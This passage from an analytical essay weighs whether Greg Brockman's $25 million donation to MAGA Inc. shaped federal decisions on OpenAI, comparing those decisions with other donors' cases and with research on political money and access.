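In June 2025, before Brockman's gift, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for military and administrative work. A month later the department gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI.

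OpenAI reached the more controversial agreement, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks, on February 27, 2026, about five and a half months after the gift. Anthropic already had such access, but it had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose and wanted to forbid their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

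Altman said the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The limits sounded much like Anthropic's, but critics doubted that the contract's wording enforced them. A few days later, OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy."

This decision is the most suspicious of those that followed the gift, because the government punished Anthropic and turned to OpenAI, a competitor whose president had given $25 million. If officials accepted from OpenAI the same limits they had rejected from Anthropic, it may have been because they trusted a company with friendlier politics, and the gift could have contributed to that trust.

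But the public dispute with Anthropic explains why the Pentagon needed another supplier that week, and few companies had good enough models. OpenAI was the obvious choice even without a donation. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and objected to the supply-chain label for Anthropic, which would be unlikely if it were trying to destroy a rival. The contract negotiators' messages would be much better evidence than the timing. If Pentagon officials never discussed the gift and OpenAI's contract contained real concessions that Anthropic had refused to make, the suspicion that the donation influenced the contract would be much weaker.

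The agreement was not a pure gain for OpenAI either, since it made the QuitGPT boycott much larger.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On September 11, 2025, one day before MAGA Inc. received the money, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they could lead to an enforcement case.

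The FTC became more threatening to OpenAI in 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

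The FTC's subpoenas are the strongest evidence that the gift did not buy OpenAI general protection. Trump had removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so holdovers from the Biden administration can't explain the investigation. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI alongside Anthropic, whose relations with the administration were far worse.

However, a subpoena is only a demand for information, and the FTC may never bring a case. If it fined Anthropic but quietly dropped its investigation of similar conduct by OpenAI, the episode would start to support the opposite conclusion.

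### Meetings with Trump

Greg Brockman had access to the president, including at the White House dinner of September 4, 2025. The White House had reason to invite him as a leader of a large technology company. His invitation is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's importance than of access bought with the Brockmans' donation, unless they had already promised the money.

Most of the other known occasions came afterward: the ballroom fundraiser and the Tokyo trip in October, the Saudi state dinner in November and the Kennedy Center Honors in December. Brockman's job could explain the Tokyo trip, where Trump was promoting American business, but it explains an arts gala less well. The couple's new prominence as donors probably helped them get some of these invitations. They may also have sought out more political events that fall because they had decided to enter politics, in which case that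 decision would explain both the gift and their attendance.

A conversation at dinner could have touched on permits or chips without appearing in any public record. Being in the room also would not guarantee that Trump listened. In September 2026, as AI executives were talking about a slowdown, he rejected the push for new guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. By that fall, Brockman was running much of OpenAI, so it would be even harder to attribute any invitation he received to a donation from the year before.

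### Favorable and unfavorable decisions

| Decision | Date | Before or after the gift | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order | January 20, 2025 | Before | Favorable |
| White House hosts the Stargate launch | January 21, 2025 | Before | Favorable |
| Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million | June 2025 | Before | Favorable |
| Budget law cuts wind and solar credits | July 4, 2025 | Before | Unfavorable |
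| Order to speed up data center permits | July 23, 2025 | Before | Favorable |
| FTC study of chatbots and children | September 11, 2025 | Before, by one day | Unfavorable |
| Push for faster grid connections | October 23, 2025 | After | Favorable |
| Sacks rules out a bailout | November 6, 2025 | After | Unfavorable |
| Commerce withdraws the reporting rule | By mid-December 2025 | After | Favorable |
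| Executive order against state AI laws | December 11, 2025 | After | Favorable |
| Agreement on classified Pentagon networks | February 27, 2026 | After | Favorable, but costly with customers |
| Commerce drops draft chip export permits | March 13, 2026 | After | Favorable |
| Trump declines to sign the model review order | May 2026 | After | Against OpenAI's stated position |
| FTC subpoenas | Summer 2026 | After | Unfavorable |

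Four of the six federal decisions before Greg Brockman's September 12 donation were favorable to OpenAI, as were five of the eight after it, a slightly lower share. Citing only the five favorable decisions after the donation would misleadingly suggest that the government rewarded OpenAI for its president's gift. Defending the gift by citing only the subpoenas, the refused bailout and the abandoned order would be equally misleading.

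The counts are rough. They give a classified defense agreement the same weight as an unfinished proposal about the grid, though the agreement matters far more, and someone else might add or remove a few rows. Most of the favorable decisions also helped the whole industry, including companies whose leaders gave MAGA Inc. nothing, so they can't show whether the Brockmans received anything in return.

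Decisions on which AI companies disagreed are more useful for judging whether the donation influenced policy. OpenAI got the work when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. But Trump sided with Musk and Zuckerberg, who reportedly opposed the model review order, over OpenAI, which supported it. Musk had given MAGA Inc. a fifth as much as the Brockmans.

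## Whether large gifts buy access or policy

There is good evidence that political donors get meetings with powerful people more easily than others do. The evidence that they get the policies they want is much weaker, and most of it concerns gifts thousands of times smaller than $25 million. OpenAI's record alone can't show whether a gift like the Brockmans' buys anything, because one company provides too few decisions to compare. Other MAGA Inc. donors and decades of research on political money provide more evidence.

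### Reynolds American and flavored vapes

The tobacco company Reynolds American gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on April 30, 2026. Two days later, one of its executives, two of its lobbyists and two executives from its rival Altria had lunch with Trump at his golf club in Jupiter, Florida. When they complained about how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated their industry, Trump interrupted to phone the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary. Makary didn't answer, so Trump complained to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and to Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s FDA Reversed Policy on Flavored Vapes*, which relays a New York Times report.

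On May 8 the FDA issued guidance that made some unlicensed vapes and nicotine pouches, including flavored vapes, a low priority for enforcement. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026) noted that as recently as May 6 the FDA had denied on its website having any such broad policy. Makary, who had told people close to him that he could not in good conscience approve flavored vapes, resigned on May 12.

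Crosby and Sims (2026) present the case as one of several in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, an article in the newsletter Popular Information. They write that the FDA allowed Reynolds to sell fruit-flavored vapes, which overstates the change a little. The guidance does not make unlicensed products legal (National Law Review, *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026). Under it, the FDA probably won't take action against companies that sell them, which is worth a lot of money to those companies but is easier for a later president to reverse than legalization would be.

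Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Reynolds in August 2026 that the company had apparently "successfully bribed" the administration. He noted that it had supplied more than half of the $9.6 million that MAGA Inc. raised in April. His letter, which opens an investigation, is an accusation based on press reports. The Times itself found "no definitive evidence" linking the guidance to the lunch or the donation. Wyden asked the company for its documents on the gift, and the committee should be able to demand them once Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

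White House spokesman Kush Desai said science was the "only guiding factor" in the administration's health policy, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* (2026). The White House did not comment on the industry's donations, and Reynolds did not respond to questions. Altria told Reuters that the guidance would help fight the illegal market, according to Rumney's *US senators question Big Tobacco on lobbying related to FDA policy shift* (2026).

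Trump also had reasons besides the $5 million to want the policy. He had campaigned in 2024 on saving flavored vapes, and a vaping trade group told its members in April that it had already met with the White House. KFF Health News found that he owned up to $1.64 million of stock in another tobacco company, Philip Morris. The guidance came six days after the lunch, so officials may well have begun drafting it before the lunch. The gift may have helped Reynolds get the lunch, which may have sped up a decision Trump already favored.

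Even so, this evidence is stronger than any the public has about the Brockmans. People briefed on the lunch have described what the donor asked for and whom the president called about it. There is no comparable account of any conversation between Greg Brockman and Trump.

### Crypto.com and prediction markets

Crypto.com runs a prediction market, where people bet on events such as elections and ball games. To avoid state gambling laws, prediction-market companies want these bets to be overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator of financial contracts. According to Crosby and Sims, the CFTC backed Crypto.com in a lawsuit over this issue in early 2026, 25 days after the company's operator gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. In April the agency sued several states that were trying to restrict prediction markets.

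The 25-day gap is less striking because Crypto.com had already given $30 million over the previous year, so a helpful decision was likely to come fairly soon after one of its gifts. The company gave $10 million in February 2025, and in March the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided not to pursue a case against it, according to the Brennan Center. But the SEC was dropping many cryptocurrency cases that spring, so its decision may not have been connected to the gift.

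The CFTC's position also helped Crypto.com's competitors Kalshi and Polymarket. Both had hired Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser, NOTUS reported, which gives critics another possible explanation for the policy. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston has denied that donations shape Trump's decisions, according to AlterNet.

### Extremity Care and Medicare

Extremity Care sells skin substitutes, which are bandages for wounds that heal slowly. In February 2025 the company gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Crosby and Sims report that six days later Trump criticized a pending Biden administration rule that would have stopped Medicare from covering the company's products. In April the Trump administration delayed the rule until January 2026, and later withdrew it. During the delay, Medicare kept paying up to thousands of dollars per square inch for skin substitutes.

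Trump's post is the most suspicious part of this sequence, because Medicare's rules for bandages are an obscure subject for a president. But in January 2026 Medicare began paying a flat rate of about $127 per square centimeter (roughly $820 per square inch), which officials expected to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. If the company bought anything, it was probably only several more months of high prices.

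### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Crosby and Sims acknowledge that correlation is not causation, but they call the cases "a pattern." They chose the cases because the donors had received or were seeking favorable treatment, so the list can't show how often donors succeed.

Suppose 100 companies want something from the government. Fifty of them give to MAGA Inc., and 20 of those get what they want. A reporter could write 20 accurate stories about donors who later won a favorable decision. If 20 of the 50 companies that gave nothing also got what they wanted, the donations made no visible difference. If only five did, the donations may have mattered a great deal. A reader would need to know about the other 80 companies to tell which was the case, because the 20 stories would be the same either way.

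The timing of a gift can also mislead. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss gave $10 million after the administration had moved to cancel an enforcement action against their cryptocurrency exchange (Brewster, 2026, *Crypto Investor Twins Gave MAGA Inc. PAC $10 Million After Regulatory Win*). Less than four months after the FDA authorized its products, the vape maker Juul gave $1 million. Such gifts could be payment for a favor, but the donors could also support a president because his policies suit them.

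Sometimes a gift falls between two government decisions and could look like thanks for the first or a request for the second. In January, a satellite equipment company backed by the investor Phillip Sarofim announced a $200 million financing package, mostly from a federal bank. Sarofim gave $1 million on August 21, 2026, and the bank increased its loan to $280 million in September.

Trump pardoned Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, weeks after his mother, Elizabeth Fago, gave $1 million. According to the Brennan Center, Walczak's pardon application mentioned her political donations, presumably because he thought they would help. Most of the federal decisions that favored OpenAI also favored its competitors, so they are weaker evidence of a personal favor than this pardon, which benefited one person.

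Some donors may also give to avoid harm. Jon Golinger of Public Citizen compared MAGA Inc.'s fundraising to "a legalized shakedown", which would make the donors partly victims. In May 2026 the FDA accused QOL Medical, a drug company, of misleading doctors and gave it 15 days to respond. Its chief executive sent MAGA Inc. $1 million within those 15 days, and by July the FDA had taken no further action. The inaction might be ordinary bureaucratic slowness. If the Brockmans gave partly to keep the administration friendly, any benefit would be just as hard to detect, because it would consist of actions the administration didn't take against OpenAI.

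### An experiment on access

At least one MAGA Inc. donor seems to have paid directly for time with the president. The cryptocurrency investor Eric Schiermeyer got a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago "in exchange for donations" totaling $1 million, according to Revolving Door Project's *Week 29*. For most donors, it is hard to know whether they would have gotten a meeting without donating, because they tend to be prominent and to give to politicians who already agree with them.

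*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 paper by Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman (not Greg Brockman), avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, wanted to attend each meeting.

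The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones. In each set, one office chosen at random received an email describing the visitors as "active political donors", and the other two received the same email with the words "concerned constituents" instead. The email did not name the campaigns the visitors had supported, so an office could not tell whether they had donated to its own member.

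| Who agreed to meet the visitors | Described as donors (64 offices) | Described as constituents (127 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those two | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone from the office | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Offices were no more likely to grant donors a meeting, but they sent more senior people to meet them. Chance alone would produce gaps as large as those in the first two rows less than 1% of the time. Donors clearly had an advantage, but its exact size is uncertain because the first row compares only eight offices with three. The word "donors" may also have made the group seem better organized or more serious about the bill.

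The experiment provides little evidence about whether donations influence policy. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate for both kinds of email, and the House never voted on it.

Kalla and Broockman suggested in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that very large donors must get a hearing much more easily than these ordinary donors did. That is probably true of a rich person unknown in Washington, but it is less clear for Greg Brockman, who could already get officials' attention as president of OpenAI. The gift probably increased his access less than being identified as a donor increased a constituent's, though it could still have affected how often and how warmly Trump received him.

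### Studies of votes and share prices

In 2003, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed the many attempts to measure whether contributions change how legislators vote. Kalla and Broockman report that, by the review's count, more than 75% of this research was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

The poor results may be due to the method. If donors give mostly to politicians who already agree with them, money will appear to influence votes even when it doesn't. If they give mostly to wavering politicians, the money might change votes and still seem ineffective, because those politicians vote the donors' way less often than loyal allies do. Separating these effects requires knowing how the same politician would have voted without the money, which a comparison of votes and donations can't show.

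Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch looked at share prices instead in a 2020 paper, which they summarized for the Cato Institute. If donations bought valuable favors, a company's share price should rise when a candidate it has supported wins. They compared companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost, because the outcome of a very close election is largely a matter of luck.

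Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. That version covered 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010 and nearly 150,000 contributions from corporate PACs. A win raised the donor company's value by an average of 0.05%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also used betting odds from 119 Senate races to test whether a company's share price rose as the candidate it had backed became more likely to win, and again found no clear effect.

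The study rules out an average gain of more than about 0.3% of a company's value for each additional winner the company has supported. A gain within that limit would distort the economy little, but it could still be far larger than the donation. The typical company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, so a 0.3% gain would be $3 million, or 800 times what it gave.

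For the Brockmans, a gain of 0.3% on a $30 billion stake in OpenAI would be $90 million, more than three times the gift to MAGA Inc. A favor too small for this method to detect could therefore still have made them a large profit.

Other share-price studies disagree with one another. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, looked only at close special elections and found that companies supporting the winners outperformed those supporting the losers by 1.7% to 6.8% of their value. Special elections are held on their own dates, so other election news is less likely to affect share prices, but they are far less common. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined court and regulatory decisions that changed the rules on political money. These decisions affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving but had no apparent effect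 on the companies' value.

Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov (2010), in *Corporate Political Contributions and Stock Returns*, found that companies supporting more candidates later had higher stock returns. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of close elections, because well-run companies may be better at both business and politics.

Executives tend to donate more to politicians whose work affects their companies than to other politicians. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022) reports that a 2022 study by Teso attributes only 13% of that gap to an attempt to gain influence. This gives some support to donors who say they act on their beliefs, but the figure is an average and is little help in explaining a gift as unusual as the Brockmans'.

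### Why a gift to a president's fund may be different

Most of this research concerns donations that federal law caps. A corporate PAC can give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, which the Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* calls too little to buy much. The Council represents corporate PACs and wants to defend them, but the point is reasonable. The Brockmans gave 2,500 times that amount, so a finding that capped gifts have no effect is weak evidence about theirs.

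The recipient's power matters as much as the size of the gift. A single legislator needs hundreds of colleagues to change a law, whereas a president can phone the official in charge, as Trump did at the Reynolds lunch. Kellogg Insight notes that the close-election method also leaves out the most powerful legislators, because committee chairs rarely have close races. The method may therefore miss the politicians who could do the most for a donor.

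Capped donations also leave out much of what companies spend on politics. *Disguised Contributions to Political Campaigns* finds that companies at the legal donation limit spend an extra $549,000 per election cycle on lobbying, and that their chief executives personally give more to the same candidates. So an executive's donations sometimes serve as an extension of the company's. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility that Brockman's gift did too, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was behind it.

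But a large gift to a president could also buy less than people expect. MAGA Inc. took in about $475 million in two years, so Trump could risk disappointing a donor who supplied 5% of it. Many donors made requests, and some of these conflicted, as Musk's and OpenAI's did on the proposed review of AI models. Trump could not run again, so he did not need the money for his own reelection. Large gifts also attract reporters, which makes an obvious favor more politically damaging.

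Researchers could learn more by checking whether federal agencies granted donors' requests more often after the donations than before. The Brockmans' gift would be poorly suited to a share-price study because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly.

### What the law counts as an exchange

*The appearance and the reality of quid pro quo corruption* (Robertson, Winkelman and colleagues, 2016) explains that the Supreme Court allows limits on campaign money only if they target quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down a limit on the total that one person could give to all federal candidates and parties. In the lead opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts defined quid pro quo corruption as a direct exchange of an official act for money, and excluded the influence and access that donors may gain. A politician can therefore listen more closely to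 donors, and even feel grateful to them, without being corrupt in the legal sense.

*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) narrowed the meaning of an official act. Bob McDonnell, the governor of Virginia, and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction, holding that an official act must be a decision or action on a specific government matter. Setting up a meeting or calling another official is not enough by itself, but pressing another official to make such a decision can be.

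Under this test, the lunch with Reynolds was not an official act. Trump's calls might have been, if he pressed Kennedy or Oz to change the vaping policy. Prosecutors would still have to show that he did it in return for the $5 million. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Court required an explicit promise before prosecutors could treat campaign contributions as extortion. In 2024 it made cases against presidents harder by giving them broad immunity for official acts and barring prosecutors from examining their motives for those acts.

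Greg Brockman's invitations to White House dinners would not count as official acts, but Trump's order against state AI laws would, because signing it was a formal use of his power. But there is no public evidence that the Brockmans asked for the order in return for their gift, or that anyone promised it to them.

Most critics of the Brockmans' gift have not alleged a specific exchange. Campaign Legal Center names Greg Brockman among the AI industry's large donors, but its accusation is against a system of fundraising. It calls Trump's fundraising for his inauguration "an open invitation for corporate bribery." Wyden's letter to Reynolds, by contrast, identifies a specific payment, request and decision.

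The gift could have changed federal policy even if nobody broke the law. The Court deliberately kept the legal test narrow to protect political giving as a form of free speech. For example, the gift could have made Trump think a little more kindly of OpenAI, and that could have tipped a close decision.

### Whether legal influence harms democracy

Campaign Legal Center argues that this kind of influence is harmful even though it is legal, because it drowns out people who can't afford it. Officials have limited time, so meeting with donors leaves them less for everyone else. The group estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to the industry's political groups before the 2026 midterms. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. The Brennan Center adds that even the appearance of bought policy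 damages people's trust in government.

Donors can reply that they are supporting policies they believe in, as other citizens do when they volunteer or vote. Trump approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2017, after the energy industry had given nearly $1 million to his campaign. But he had supported the industry from the start of his candidacy, and Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight that it was unclear whether the money had changed his mind. The same could be true of Trump and AI. Both sides of some disputes also receive money. In the Bores primary, groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent Leading the Future.

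This reply answers the charge of bribery well, but it is weaker against the complaint about unequal influence, because a sincere donor with $25 million still has a much better chance of being heard than an equally sincere person with $25. The midterms give the donors' side another argument, since MAGA Inc. spent about $471 million in 2026 and voters were still able to reject its party, which lost both chambers.

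Elections are a poor check on donors' influence between votes. A voter who dislikes data centers can oppose a candidate who supports them, but cannot respond to what a donor tells the president over dinner. Congress could require the White House to publish the president's meetings with large donors if the main worry is secret deals. Reducing unequal influence would instead require limits on donations to super PACs, which the courts have not allowed since 2010.
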